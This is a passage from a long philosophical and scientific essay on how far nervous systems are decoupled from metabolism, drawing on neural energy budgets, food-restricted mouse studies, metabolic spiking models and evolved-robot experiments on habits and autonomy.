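Like a cell's regulators, a nervous system needs a link back to its base, and hunger, pain and pleasure help to provide one. Barandiaran and Moreno treat such body signals as strong disturbances of neural activity that mostly work by changing the general state of the nervous system, for example through neurons that release dopamine. The signals push behaviour towards certain goals without specifying each movement, so a hungry fox may hunt, scavenge or dig up food it buried earlier.

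In *Behavioral Adaptive Autonomy* (2004), Barandiaran describes the link between metabolism and the nervous system in more detail. He borrows the term "essential variables" from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby for quantities, such as blood glucose, that must stay within limits for the organism to survive. Sensors inside the body turn the state of these variables into "value signals", which affect which connections between sensing and moving become stable. Metabolism thus registers whether the animal's behaviour has brought in enough matter and energy, but doesn't determine which of the many adequate behaviours the animal adopts.

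Global coupling is the broader requirement that behaviour must ultimately meet the needs of the metabolism that supports it. This requirement holds even when body signals fail, since an animal that stopped feeling hunger would still starve without food. It also leaves animals considerable freedom. A kitten can spend the afternoon chasing string as long as it eats later, and Barandiaran and Moreno don't specify how much an animal can do that serves no bodily need.

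Pacific salmon are difficult to fit into this account. They stop feeding, swim upriver on their reserves, spawn and die. This behaviour runs down the metabolism that supports it, although nothing has gone wrong with the fish. Barandiaran and Moreno could reply that the biological demands on behaviour include reproduction and care for kin as well as metabolic upkeep, as they say in a note. But then the salmon's survival is no longer the only standard for its behaviour, and the norm becomes harder to derive from self-maintenance alone.

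Global coupling also affects where an animal's norms come from in this theory. Barandiaran and Moreno write that the limits of viability are defined from outside the processes of sensing and moving, because the body's needs set them. They leave to other work the question of whether behaviour can acquire its own norms. Moreno and Lasa use "autonomy" for the nervous system only to mean partial independence, and state that it is not autonomous in the way the whole animal is. So the agent in this theory is the animal, even though its nervous system runs largely by its own dynamics. Even a close comparison between AI and a nervous system would therefore compare AI with only part of an agent.

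### How the idea developed

Moreno and Lasa introduced the term "hierarchical decoupling" for decoupling in which one system also produces the other. In their account, metabolism and the nervous system each regulate the conditions the other needs to exist, so only the two together are fully autonomous.

Barandiaran's 2004 paper separated this into four properties:

1. Metabolism builds and maintains the nervous system but underdetermines its state.
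2. Metabolism depends on the nervous system, because the organism survives through behaviour that neurons control.
3. Metabolism regulates the nervous system indirectly, through the success or failure of that behaviour.
4. The nervous system keeps its own patterns of activity stable when something disturbs them.

The paper uses the name "hierarchical decoupling" only for the first of these. Barandiaran adds that metabolism acts on the nervous system only as a set of control parameters. The heat under a pan of water is a control parameter because it determines whether the water begins to circulate, but not where each current rises. In *Agency in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Moreno and Etxeberria (2005) argue that building oneself and acting on the world became distinguishable during evolution only in groups that grew larger and depended on movement. The 2008 paper then introduced the predictive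 test.

In 2003, Moreno and Lasa also described a second decoupling, within the vertebrate nervous system, which later accounts largely leave out although it complicates them. The autonomic nervous system controls the heart, blood vessels and other internal organs, mostly through reflexes that they compare to a thermostat. Receptors in the blood vessels detect pressure, oxygen and acidity, and the autonomic system adjusts the circulation accordingly. The rest of the nervous system, which they call somatic, handles sensing and moving. Large brains need this finely controlled blood supply, and the control takes more neurons, so brains and circulation developed together. Moreno and Lasa think this is one reason why vertebrates could become big, fast and clever, while an octopus tires quickly. They allow that some invertebrates may have had something similar.

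Neurons that track blood pressure from one heartbeat to the next fit the predictive test poorly. The state of the circulation ought to predict their activity very well, because their function is to respond to it. If we counted the blood as part of these neurons' environment, almost any bodily influence on the brain could count as sensing. It seems better to say that hierarchical decoupling applies unevenly. The somatic system has more freedom because the autonomic system stays closely tied to the body and keeps the body supplied.

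### Other accounts of the first nervous systems

In Barandiaran and Moreno's account, neurons connected sense organs to muscles as bodies grew and the distance between the two increased. In *An option space for early neural evolution*, Jékely, Keijzer and Godfrey-Smith (2015) distinguish input–output models, which emphasize this path from sensing to acting, from internal coordination models, in which nervous systems coordinate the activity of a body's many cells, especially muscle cells.

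Keijzer, van Duijn and Lyon (2013) defend an internal coordination model, the skin brain thesis, in *What nervous systems do*. They propose that nervous systems evolved to manage a new tissue, muscle, which lay in a broad sheet beneath the skin. For the animal to move, contractions had to form an organized pattern over the whole sheet. The main connections in such a nervous system run across the muscle, at right angles to the route from sense organ to muscle. Keijzer (2015) extends the idea to the origins of animal sensing in *Moving and sensing without input and output*.

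If the thesis is right, nervous systems first evolved to make the body move as one, and fast links from the senses came later. Activity that neurons generate among themselves would then be as old as nervous systems, which supports the claim that metabolism underdetermines it. The predictive test would need some adjustment, because the best predictors of a neuron's state in such an early nerve net would presumably be its neighbours and the muscle beneath it, and the outside world would add little. Keijzer and colleagues regard the nervous system as what turns a large mass of cells into a single moving unit, which makes it harder to picture as a controller that happens to sit inside a body. A nervous system kept alive without any muscle might be just as active, but it could no longer do what, on this account, nervous systems evolved to do.

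Jékely's chemical brain hypothesis holds that the first networks carried signals through chemicals that diffused between cells. *Multiple Origins of Neurons From Secretory Cells* traces the general idea that neurons descend from secreting cells back to proposals of the 1950s. Jékely's version, as *Elementary nervous systems* recounts it, starts from a sheet of cells whose hairs both sense and move. The cells begin to coordinate by releasing neuropeptides, short chains of amino acids that diffuse to their neighbours, and some of them specialize in sensing and secretion. In larger bodies diffusion becomes inefficient, so the secreting cells grow long branches. Synapses evolve last, between cells of the same type, and let those cells release their peptides all at once.

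Jékely supports this with evidence from living animals. *Trichoplax*, a flat sea creature a few millimetres across, has no neurons or muscles, but it has more than ten neuropeptides in distinct cell types, and adding some of them to the water makes it crinkle, rotate or flatten. *Dense and distributed neuropeptide network in the nerve net of Hydra vulgaris* reports a rich chemical network in *Hydra*, a small freshwater relative of jellyfish, and describes it as consistent with the idea that nervous systems began with peptides. This is fairly weak support, because *Hydra* already has a nerve net and its peptides might have multiplied after the net evolved. Jékely presents the hypothesis as one for experiments to test.

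The hypothesis is consistent with the diffusion argument. Jékely estimates that a peptide-releasing cell can signal across a few tens of micrometres, and the formula gives a diffusion time of about a second for 30 micrometres. This matches the observation that peptide signals take seconds and synaptic ones milliseconds. But the hypothesis weakens the argument from interference. Barandiaran and Moreno hold that chemical signals act directly on metabolism because they diffuse through the body. A peptide affects only cells that have a matching receptor, and a chain of five amino acids has 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible sequences. Many separate signals can therefore pass through the same fluid without interfering with each other. If so, decoupling was under way before there were synapses, and neurons mainly made signalling faster and extended its range.

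According to Jékely, these chemical networks still modulate every circuit in every nervous system, and almost all neurons in the mammalian neocortex produce neuropeptides and have receptors for them. Peptides can also signal internal states such as hunger. Barandiaran and Moreno can accept this, since they include neuromodulators among the variables that a model of neural activity needs. But it means that the state of the body may influence the network throughout, not only at a few entry points. A peptide whose level rises with hunger is both a sign of the body's metabolic state and a neural signal, so the result of the predictive test will depend partly on whether the peptide is counted as a metabolic or a neural variable.

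## How far the decoupling goes: evidence from the brain

Barandiaran and Moreno gave no measurements for either sense of decoupling, within a single neuron or between the nervous system and the rest of the body. But neuroscientists have estimated how much energy neural signals use, recorded from the brains of underfed mice, and modelled how a neuron's energy supply might make it fire. Their work supports the claim about the whole body fairly well, but not the claim about the single neuron.

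### What neural activity costs

An adult human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight and uses about 20 per cent of its energy. Neurons use much of this energy to pump out the sodium ions that enter them during electrical signalling. For every three ions, the pumps use one molecule of ATP, the substance that carries energy to most processes in a cell. Researchers can therefore estimate how much energy a signal requires by working out how much sodium enters.

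*An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (Attwell and Laughlin, 2001) estimates how rodents use signalling energy in grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the brain's synapses. It attributes 47 per cent of that energy to action potentials and 34 per cent to the effects of the transmitter glutamate on the neurons that receive it. Another 13 per cent maintains the resting potential, the voltage across a neuron's membrane when it isn't firing.

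Their figure for action potentials relied on measurements from the giant axon of the squid, which lets in about four times as much sodium as the change in voltage requires. Later recordings showed that neurons in the mammalian cortex let in only 1.24 times the minimum, so Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, recalculated the budget. As a rough approximation, if action potentials used 47 units of energy out of 100 before, they now use 47 × 1.24 / 4, or about 14.6, and the total falls to 67.6. Their share is then about 22 per cent, while the share for receiving signals rises to 50 per cent and that for the resting potential to 19 per cent. The full calculation gives 21, 50 and 20 per cent, so receiving signals uses more than twice as much energy as firing.

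These budgets are models, and they differ. Howarth and colleagues assume that a quarter of the cortex's energy goes on housekeeping, such as replacing worn-out molecules, which leaves 44 per cent for synapses. They also cite estimates that housekeeping takes as much as half of the whole brain's energy. *Direct energy consumption by inhibitory GABAA receptors*, a review from 2026, puts the synapses' share of the brain's energy at 80 per cent. According to *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, earlier budgets may have underestimated how much energy neurons use to recycle vesicles, the small packets from which they release transmitter.

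On any of these figures, neural activity uses enough energy to limit how neurons can encode information. Attwell and Laughlin predict that no more than about 15 per cent of neurons should be active at the same time. Metabolism therefore limits how many neurons fire, but it does not select which ones. There are about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ ways to pick 15 active neurons out of 100, and if the neurons are alike, every pattern uses the same amount of energy.

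Whole-brain measurements also suggest that total energy use reveals little about what a person is doing. *The restless brain* reports that a mental task often adds less than 5 per cent to the resting brain's energy use. Watching television after a hard day therefore saves the brain very little energy, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025), which describes a review by Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025), *The metabolic costs of cognition*. Totals can hide larger local changes, though even within one region energy and output may be only loosely connected. Howarth and colleagues calculate that if the Purkinje cells, the main output neurons of the cerebellar cortex, doubled their firing from 50 to 100 spikes a second, the region's signalling energy would rise by only 8 per cent.

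Fuel use can also change when the amount of activity does not. In a July 2026 preprint, *Learning Shapes the Energy Cost of Neural Tasks*, Xue, Rezayat and colleagues measured glucose inside neurons in behaving mice, along with calcium, which rises when neurons fire. Once the mice had learned a task, their neurons used less glucose to perform it. This happened in several kinds of learning, in some cases without any change in overall calcium activity. Overall calcium is a coarse measure, and the neurons may have settled into a pattern of activity that uses less energy but leaves overall calcium unchanged. Even so, the neural change seems to have altered energy use, rather than metabolism dictating activity.

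### When the blood stops

Neurons still depend on their blood supply. When the heart stops, a person usually loses consciousness within about ten seconds, and electrodes on the scalp stop picking up electrical activity within about half a minute. For the first few minutes, most of the neurons and their connections are still in place, and activity can return if blood flow resumes.

The brain therefore stops working long before its structure breaks down. In the terms of the three-equation model, the control state n would stop changing properly while the control structure θ was still almost intact. The model instead let control outlast its base until the structure decayed. That fits a lac repressor, which needs no energy to stay attached to DNA, but a neuron needs a constant supply of energy even to remain ready to fire. So although nervous systems can do far more than the lac operon, they depend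 more on metabolism from one second to the next.

This dependence is especially easy to see at synapses. When experimenters block ATP production, the ends of axons become much worse at retrieving used vesicles, and transmission suffers. Normally this doesn't happen because supply keeps up. *Cognitive demand as a neurometabolic stress test in diabetes-associated cognitive impairment*, a review from October 2026, makes the point that mental effort increases the work of the local energy supply without ATP having to run down first. Most of the time, neurons can signal without being limited by their metabolism only because it keeps pace with them, so their independence is partly a product of metabolic regulation.

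### Underfed mice with blurred vision

*Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity* (Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a long food shortage upsets this arrangement. The researchers gave adult male mice so little food that over two to three weeks their weight fell to 85 per cent of normal. The mice ate until they were full before each recording, so that any effect would come from the long shortage and not from immediate hunger. They watched films of natural scenes, awake but with their heads held still, while the researchers recorded from single neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes.

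The currents that excite these neurons were 29 per cent smaller than in well-fed mice, so the pumps needed 29 per cent less ATP to reverse them. A fluorescent ATP sensor confirmed that the tissue was using ATP more slowly. Yet the neurons fired just as often, and recordings from slices of the same brain area helped to explain how. Each open glutamate receptor channel conducted about 37 per cent less, but two other changes made up for this. The neurons' electrical resistance was 22 per cent higher, so a given current changed their voltage more, and their resting voltage was 6 to 7 millivolts closer to the threshold for firing.

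The saving made the neurons less precise. Because they sat closer to the threshold, weak inputs were more likely to set off a spike. A neuron in this area typically responds best to stripes at one angle, and in the underfed mice the range of angles that excited it was 32 per cent wider. A computer program could still use the activity of many neurons to tell an outdoor scene from a view of the home cage, but it did worse at telling apart scenes from the same place. The mice had similar trouble in a water tank, where they had to swim towards one of two striped patterns to find a hidden platform. When the angles of the stripes differed by 7.5 degrees, the underfed mice chose wrongly more often than the others. The two groups did not differ significantly at 10 degrees, or at 5, where the task was hard for both.

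So a body's metabolic state can change how its cortex works, even after a full meal and without changing the average firing rate. This counts against the claim that firing and metabolism hardly interfere, because the receptors, resistance and resting voltage that changed with the body's reserves are all part of the machinery that produces spikes.

The underfed mice had much lower blood levels of leptin, a hormone that fat tissue releases in proportion to how much fat there is. A single large meal did not sharpen their neurons' responses, but ten days of added leptin did. This suggests that the cortex was responding to a signal about the body's reserves, rather than simply being forced to economize by a lack of fuel in its neurons. The added leptin produced a response that the food supply did not justify, as IPTG does in bacteria that have no lactose.

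The effect may not extend to female mice. In *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*, Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2024) put females through the same weight loss as males. Leptin fell by 28 per cent in females, which was not statistically significant, compared with 72 per cent in males. The changes in the females' visual cortex were not significant either. ATP use fell by 12 per cent and selectivity for angles by 13 per cent, about half as much as in males. A smaller effect in females is still possible, since the changes ran in the same direction. The comparison reused imaging data from the earlier male mice, so it provides less independent support for the male result than new data would. The pattern still fits the idea that leptin mediates the effect, because females lost less leptin and less visual precision than males.

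The consequences can be more serious in insects. Padamsey and colleagues cite experiments in which starving fruit flies shut down the neural pathways they need for long-term memory. When researchers switched these pathways back on, the flies could form long-term memories again, but fewer flies survived. The memories were presumably as good as any other fly's, but a starving fly could not spare the energy to make them. Global coupling describes this kind of failure.

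### Spikes that burn spare fuel

Leptin acts over days. A faster and closer link between metabolism and firing would be harder to reconcile with decoupling, and Chintaluri and Vogels (2023) propose one in *Metabolically regulated spiking could serve neuronal energy homeostasis*. Neurons often fire without an apparent trigger, in sleep, at rest and even in a dish, although each spike uses energy. Chintaluri and Vogels suggest that neurons fire some of these spikes in order to use up energy.

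The idea depends on how mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce most of its ATP, behave when demand is low:

1. Mitochondria pass electrons along a chain of proteins, and this drives protons across a membrane.
2. The protons flow back through an enzyme that turns ADP into ATP. When the cell uses ATP, it becomes ADP again.
3. If the neuron is quiet, it uses little ATP, so ADP runs short and the enzyme almost stops.
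4. Electrons then back up along the chain. Some escape and form reactive oxygen species, or ROS, which are toxic in large amounts.
5. A spike lets in sodium, the pumps use ATP to remove it, and the resulting ADP gets the chain moving again.

Very high demand also produces ROS, so a neuron does best at intermediate demand. Other cells can store surplus fuel as fat or glycogen, but healthy mature neurons don't seem to keep long-term reserves. Chintaluri and Vogels think neurons keep their mitochondria primed for a sudden increase in input, which exposes them to ROS when that input doesn't come.

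In their model, each neuron responds to a metabolic signal:

signal = ROS × (ATP − ATP₀)

ATP₀ is the level of ATP at which ROS is lowest. The model multiplies ROS by the difference between ATP and ATP₀ because ROS rises with both a surplus and a shortage of ATP, so ROS alone can't distinguish them. If ROS is 2 units and ATP is 3 units above ATP₀, the signal is +6, and if ATP is 3 units below, the signal is −6. The model neuron fires without any input when the signal is above an upper threshold, and can't fire when the signal is below a lower one, even if other neurons excite it.

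They then connected 10,000 such neurons, each of which received signals from a random 2 per cent of the others. While outside input kept the network busy, the metabolic signal limited its activity and kept it from growing out of control. When the input ended, the network stopped firing. Then ATP built up, a few neurons fired and set off others, and activity returned in bursts of widely varying length. The distribution of burst lengths resembles that in recordings from real tissue, but this is only modest support for the model, since other mechanisms can produce the same distribution.

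In one case, experiments have linked ROS to firing and behaviour more directly. In fruit flies, certain neurons fire faster when the fly needs sleep, and this puts it to sleep. Their potassium channels carry a subunit that responds to the chemical after-effects of ROS. When ROS is high, the channels close more slowly, the membrane recovers faster after each spike, and the next spike can follow sooner. Chintaluri and Vogels reproduced the change in firing in a model of such a neuron. They interpret it as the neuron protecting itself, but the same facts would also fit ROS serving only as a measure of how long the fly has been awake.

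Chintaluri and Vogels describe the evidence for their theory as indirect. Researchers have seen ROS rise when ATP use is low in other kinds of cell, but have not shown this in neurons. The two therefore suggest using an electric current to stop Purkinje cells from firing. If the theory is right, ATP and ROS should rise and more of the cells should die. If the cells stayed unharmed after a long period without firing, it would be hard to argue that they fire to protect themselves.

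If the theory survives, a spike would be part of the neuron's own upkeep as well as a signal to other cells, so one event would belong to both a constitutive and an interactive process, much as in a minimal cell, where the same reactions build and regulate. Metabolism would still not determine the whole pattern of activity. In the network model, surplus ATP explains why the first few neurons fire, but the connections between neurons determine where the activity goes next. Chintaluri and Vogels don't divide spikes into metabolic and synaptic ones, because any spike can serve both purposes.

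A broader theory, proposed by Rodrigo Vergara and colleagues in *The Energy Homeostasis Principle* (2019), makes energy balance the basis of behaviour in general. Vicencio, Villalobos and colleagues develop its philosophical side in a 2021 preprint, *Energy Homeostasis Principle*. In their view, each neuron only keeps its own energy in balance under local conditions, and nothing in the nervous system aims at the animal's survival. Behaviour still tends to be adaptive because evolution has eliminated arrangements in which cells that met their own needs endangered the body. Vicencio and colleagues conclude that the nervous system's workings involve no goals or norms, any more than those of a candle flame or a tornado do.

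Organizational theorists can accept much of this. They claim only that a neuron's activity can go well or badly for the organism that depends on it, not that the neuron consults a standard before it fires. An irregular heartbeat is likewise a fault, even though heart cells don't aim at anything. The principle also leaves much unexplained by energy. Many possible networks would keep their neurons in balance, so the need for balance alone doesn't explain why a given animal has the one that makes it flee from hawks. Vicencio and colleagues attribute this to natural selection, and admit that they are still far from explaining understanding.

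### The entanglement objection

An opponent of decoupling could argue from these findings that if metabolism is involved at every step, describing the nervous system as a layer on top of it is misleading. Neural signals consist of ions crossing membranes, and moving them back is one of the brain's largest uses of energy. The amount of fat on a mouse affects how sharply its visual cortex distinguishes angles, and a neuron's mitochondria may affect when it fires.

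Several philosophers have raised similar objections. In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016), Peter Godfrey-Smith uses the physical basis of metabolism to question the common view that artificial systems could have mental states like those of animals. Rosa Cao (2022) argues that what a part does limits what it can be made of, and that these limits tighten as neuroscientists discover more of what neurons do. William Bechtel and Leonardo Bich (2021) object to the picture of layers itself. They describe control in organisms as heterarchical, meaning that many control mechanisms act on the body and on one another, with none at the top. For example, fat tissue releases leptin, which adjusts the cortex that guides the animal to its food.

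Philipp Haueis and David Colaço make a milder case for including metabolism in models of cognition. According to Bielefeld University's *Thinking Takes Energy*, Haueis thinks the energy that thinking requires helps explain why attention is limited. This would not show that decoupling is wrong, because a model that leaves out metabolism can still correctly describe what neurons do, even though it doesn't explain why they don't do more.

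The stronger objections combine two questions that need separate answers. The first is whether the state of the body determines what the nervous system does. The second is whether the nervous system could do the same things without that body, or with a different kind of supply. Entanglement bears mostly on the second. Even if real neurons could not do what they do without their ions, receptors and mitochondria, the state of the body could still leave most of their activity undetermined.

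Barandiaran and Moreno can therefore reply that underdetermination and global coupling never made the nervous system independent. They would expect leptin, as a body signal, to have effects. "Hierarchical" also doesn't imply a chain of command, so control may run in both directions, as Bechtel and Bich say it does. But this reply doesn't help anyone who wants to separate the control layer from the body, because underdetermination gives no reason to think that the layer would still work outside it.

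### What could count against the reply

This reply may fit any result. If metabolism has no effect on a neuron, that counts as decoupling, and if it has one, the effect counts as a body signal. Whether any result could count against the claim depends on which version we take.

The claim that metabolism underdetermines neural activity could be false of a nervous system that only tracked how full the stomach was, but it is true of nearly any animal that can see. In one test, Padamsey and colleagues tried to identify which of 58 scenes a mouse was watching from the activity of its neurons. Identifying one of 58 equally likely scenes takes log₂ 58, or about 5.9 bits of information, while knowing whether the mouse has had enough to eat supplies at most one bit. That is too little information to determine the response of a cortex that distinguishes the scenes well.

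Barandiaran's bolder 2004 version, in which metabolism supplies only control parameters, is easier to test because such parameters should change slowly, or at least independently of the activity they influence. Leptin fits this description well. It changes over days, while neurons respond in milliseconds, and it makes the visual cortex's responses sharper or blurrier without changing which scene they represent. Hunger fits less well, because other experiments that Padamsey and colleagues mention found that it selectively affects how the cortex responds to the sight of food.

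Metabolic spiking would not fit the claim about control parameters. In Chintaluri and Vogels's model, each spike lowers the neuron's ATP, and the ATP level affects whether another spike follows. Metabolism and firing then change together, on similar timescales, and each drives the other. In the three-equation model, x would have to appear in the rule for n, and n would act on x directly within the cell, not through behaviour. The claim is testable because a convincing demonstration of this in healthy, working brains would refute it.

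Timing is a better criterion than the presence of a sensor, because an experimenter can measure it without first deciding what counts as a signal. A defender might call ROS one more body signal, since the fruit fly's potassium channels have a part that responds to it. But then any molecule that affects a neuron through a receptor or a channel would qualify, and almost everything in a cell does that. The same difficulty arose with the lac operon, over what counts as a direct input.

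Global coupling is harder to test, because an animal whose behaviour never met its metabolic needs would soon die. Every living animal therefore satisfies the requirement at least for a while, and without a time limit it is closer to a condition of survival than a prediction about the brain. Based on the starving flies, one could predict more specifically that when food is scarce, nervous systems reduce energy-intensive activity before the body fails, and that animals die sooner if experimenters prevent this. Female mice may be an exception to the first part, since their visual cortex saved little or no energy, although other tissues may have saved it instead.

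### Which kinds of decoupling hold up

The word "decoupling" thus covers several claims, and the evidence treats them differently.

| Claim | Standing | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The state of the body leaves most neural activity open | Supported | Energy use changes little from task to task, and feeding carries far less information than the senses |
| A neuron's firing and its own chemistry hardly interfere | Weakened | Underfed male mice had altered receptors, resistance and resting voltage |
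| Metabolism acts only as a slow control parameter | Partly supported | Leptin fits, hunger fits less well, and metabolic spiking would be a counterexample |
| Neurons can work without a current supply of energy | False, and not part of the theory | Brain activity stops within seconds of the blood |
| The same activity could run on a different base | Untested | None of these experiments replaced the base |

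Weakening the claim does only limited damage to the theory. Barandiaran and Moreno used low interference from metabolism to explain how neurons became free to form complex patterns of activity. The underfed mice show that neurons can keep much of this freedom while their chemistry changes. The neurons' firing rates stayed the same because several changes in the cell offset one another. If that is typical, this freedom depends more on continual adjustment by metabolism than on being shielded from it.

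This makes the untested claim harder to judge. A replacement for the body would have to deliver oxygen and glucose, and perhaps also adjust to keep neurons working when conditions change. Experiments on isolated brains and cultured neurons come closer to showing how much of this an outside supply can do.

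## Whether behaviour can maintain itself

If the state of the body does not determine most of a nervous system's activity, something else has to account for the order in that activity. Inherited wiring and the senses explain part of it. Several philosophers and roboticists, many linked to the University of the Basque Country or the University of Sussex, suggest that order can also arise because patterns of behaviour and neural activity keep one another going, much as enzymes and membranes do in a cell. Behaviour would then have norms that metabolism did not set.

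Sensorimotor autonomy is the self-maintenance of a network of habits or behaviour patterns, rather than of a body. A control layer with no metabolism might also have it, so the idea matters for AI as well as for animals.

### Norms that metabolism does not set

In his 2004 paper, Barandiaran still derived the norms of behaviour from the body's survival. Two years later, in *On What Makes Certain Dynamical Systems Cognitive*, Barandiaran and Moreno argued that this left out what is distinctive about minds. Their slogan is that "the mind has a life of its own". An animal can fail at a cognitive task without coming closer to death. In their view, the opposite of cognitive success is something like coma, madness or the loss of coherent behaviour.

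Barandiaran and Moreno give the example of a dog, Coggy, who is usually friendly to his owner Phil but barks at him one day because Phil smells different. The smell does no harm to Coggy's metabolism, and he has not learned to bark at it. They think the barking comes from a breakdown in Coggy's habitual way of identifying Phil. The example shows the kind of failure they have in mind, in which an animal's expectations no longer fit together. It is not decisive, though, because natural selection could easily have made dogs wary of a familiar shape with an unfamiliar smell.

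They build their account from "dynamic structures", patterns of neural activity that each go with one way of dealing with the surroundings, such as reaching for a cup. A dynamic structure need not be confined to one part of the brain, and it lasts only while the behaviour it produces has the right effects on the senses. Someone whose light switch has moved will reach for the old place a few times, but the pattern behind that movement will eventually change or dissolve.

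In a complex enough nervous system, these structures would also come to depend on one another, so instability in one could spread to others. Barandiaran and Moreno suggest that a new level of norms appears when behaviour serves to maintain this whole web of structures, and they set two conditions for calling the web autonomous. The first, identity, is that the web forms a cohesive unit and sustains it through its own activity. The second, agency, is that the web controls its relations with everything outside it in ways that preserve that unit.

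The web begins to form in a young animal, when the parts of the nervous system that regulate the internal organs stabilize new patterns if the resulting behaviour is good for the body. Barandiaran and Moreno describe these influences as vertical links. As patterns accumulate, horizontal links form between them, until each pattern depends more on the others than on the bodily effect that first stabilized it. Emotion, which originally served the body, then also helps to restore coherence when expectations fail.

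All this is a hypothesis. Barandiaran and Moreno say that no empirical research existed on the organization of brain activity at the scale they needed. They also define cognition as occurring only in a decoupled domain embedded in a system that builds itself, so the web would still need a living base even though it would have its own norms.

### Habits

The best-developed version of the idea replaces dynamic structures with a more familiar concept, habit. Habit was one of the most prominent ideas in the study of the mind before theories of information processing displaced it (Barandiaran Fernández and Di Paolo, 2014). William James called animals bundles of habit. Behaviourists later reduced habit to a statistical link between a stimulus and a response.

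In *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, Egbert and Barandiaran (2014) return to an older and richer notion of habit, as a pattern of sensing and moving whose stability is tied to the stability of the mechanism that produces it. Performing the habit strengthens the mechanism, which makes further performance more likely. They compare this to a path across a field, where walkers keep the grass down and the bare ground attracts more walkers.

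Ezequiel Di Paolo, Thomas Buhrmann and Barandiaran developed this into a general theory in their book *Sensorimotor Life* (2017). *The Problem of Meaning* (2022) reports their view that the processes that support a habit can lie in the nerves, the muscles and the environment, and that all of these processes depend on the habit being performed regularly. On this view, situations matter to an agent for what they contribute to its survival and also to "the stability and coherence of a sensorimotor repertoire".

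Each cigarette helps maintain a smoker's habit but harms the smoker's body, so the conditions under which the habit persists can't simply be those under which the smoker stays healthy. This is better evidence for non-metabolic norms than Coggy's bark, provided that a habit's conditions of persistence count as norms at all.

### An agent that gives itself orders

In *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007) simulated an agent with a component that chooses its goals, to show why adding such a component doesn't enable a robot to set goals of its own.

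Di Paolo and Iizuka started from an experiment by the cognitive scientist Randall Beer, in which a simulated agent moves left and right beneath falling objects and must catch circles and avoid diamonds. A small neural network controls the agent, and artificial evolution shapes the network by repeatedly selecting the most successful versions and varying them. They added an external signal that set which shape the agent had to catch, 0 for circles and 1 for diamonds. The best agents succeeded more than 85 per cent of the time with either signal.

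Di Paolo and Iizuka then replaced the external signal with the output of a circuit of two artificial neurons. The circuit oscillates when nothing is in view. When an object appears, the circuit settles at a high or a low value, depending on where it was in its cycle. The choice of goal therefore depends on both the agent's internal state and its surroundings. The agent caught some circles and avoided others, which an observer might have called capricious.

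Only the source of the instruction has changed, so this agent still does not set its own goals. Di Paolo and Iizuka point out that the circuit could sit in another room and operate the agent by remote control. It belongs to the agent only because the designer says so. They conclude that autonomy is a property of how a system is organized, and that no component can supply it as a function. Spreading the circuit across the whole network would make the problem harder to see without solving it.

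The argument about the other room doesn't quite establish this by itself. If a surgeon replaced the nerve fibres between two regions of a brain with a radio link, both regions would still belong to the same animal, because the same body would maintain them and they would both help to maintain it. The self-instructing agent has no such mutual dependence, because the circuit keeps oscillating and the network keeps following instructions whether or not the agent catches the circle.

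Di Paolo and Iizuka's own definition of an autonomous system requires this dependence. They define such a system as a network of processes, each depending on others, that actively generate and sustain an identity under precarious conditions. Metabolism is their clearest example, but they leave the definition open to other kinds of network.

### Homeostatic adaptation

In a model from 2000, Di Paolo had already made an agent's internal organization depend on how its behaviour was going. The model concerns adaptation to altered vision, which is well known in people. For eight days in the 1890s, George Stratton wore goggles that rotated his view by 180 degrees. According to *Visual adaptation*, he at first found manual tasks easier without looking, but his coordination gradually improved. *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes* (2010) describes Di Paolo's model as a minimal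 replication of a later experiment on human adaptation, which Taylor published in 1962.

The agent is a simulated robot with two wheels, a light sensor on each side and a small neural network. The experiment runs as follows:

1. Artificial evolution selects robots that approach lights and also keep the firing rates of their neurons within a set range.
2. While a neuron stays within its range, its incoming connections don't change. If it leaves the range, they begin to change and continue until it returns.
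3. The experimenter swaps the left and right sensors, which inverts the robot's visual field. A robot that used to turn towards a light now turns away from it.
4. The disruption drives neurons out of their range, so their connections change. In successful robots, firing becomes stable again only once the robot is approaching lights again.

Evolution had never exposed the robots to swapped sensors. In the version of the mechanism that Di Paolo and Iizuka describe, the rule for each connection is:

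change in connection = k · z₁ · p(z₂)

Here z₁ and z₂ are the firing rates of the sending and receiving neurons, and k is a constant that evolution sets for each connection. The function p is zero whenever the receiving neuron is within its range. If that range ran from 0.3 to 0.7 of the maximum rate, a neuron's connections would change when it fired at 0.9 but not when it fired at 0.5.

This rule does not include light. The robot recovers its old behaviour because selection favoured networks in which stable firing and approaching lights occurred together. A network could also reach stable firing while the robot sat in the dark, and Di Paolo and Iizuka claim only that some of the evolved robots have this link between stability and behaviour.

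The robot does more than a thermostat, since it reorganizes the way it controls its own behaviour. But like a thermostat, it isn't harmed when it misses its standard. A neuron that fires outside its range is not damaged, and the simulated body doesn't break down. The designer chose the range, and selection linked it to light. The experiment therefore shows that internal stability can guide a robot back to useful behaviour after a disruption nobody prepared it for, but not that the stability matters to the robot.

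Iizuka and Di Paolo later gave each neuron two ranges, one for approaching a light of type A and one for a light of type B. They presented both lights together 100 times in random positions. One robot went to B for the first 25 trials, switched to A for about 35, and then switched again. To test how firm these preferences were, they restarted the robot from its state at various points in the series and moved the lights. From its state at trial 20, it went to B for almost every arrangement. From its state at trial 25, when its preference was changing, its choice depended largely on the positions of the lights.

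No component of this robot represents its current preference. Its neural activity, its movements and the lights together keep it going to one light for a while and then let it switch. Di Paolo and Iizuka therefore consider it a better model of autonomous behaviour than the self-instructing agent, but they don't consider it autonomous. The two ranges are arbitrary and never develop. The body, the sensors and the pattern of connections are stable rather than precarious, so the robot doesn't generate its own identity.

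Less design would not necessarily help. Di Paolo and Iizuka describe robots that Elio Tuci and colleagues evolved to find a goal they could not see from a distance. A light stood near the goal in half the trials and far from it in the others, so a robot could learn which arrangement it was in and use the light from then on. When the researchers rewarded only finding the goal, the robots evolved to ignore the light and always go the same way, which worked half the time. Learning evolved only after the researchers also rewarded early generations for approaching the light. A designer may have to arrange a good deal before a robot can organize itself. The objection to the homeostatic robots is that their designers also set the standard for their success.

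### A robot made of habits

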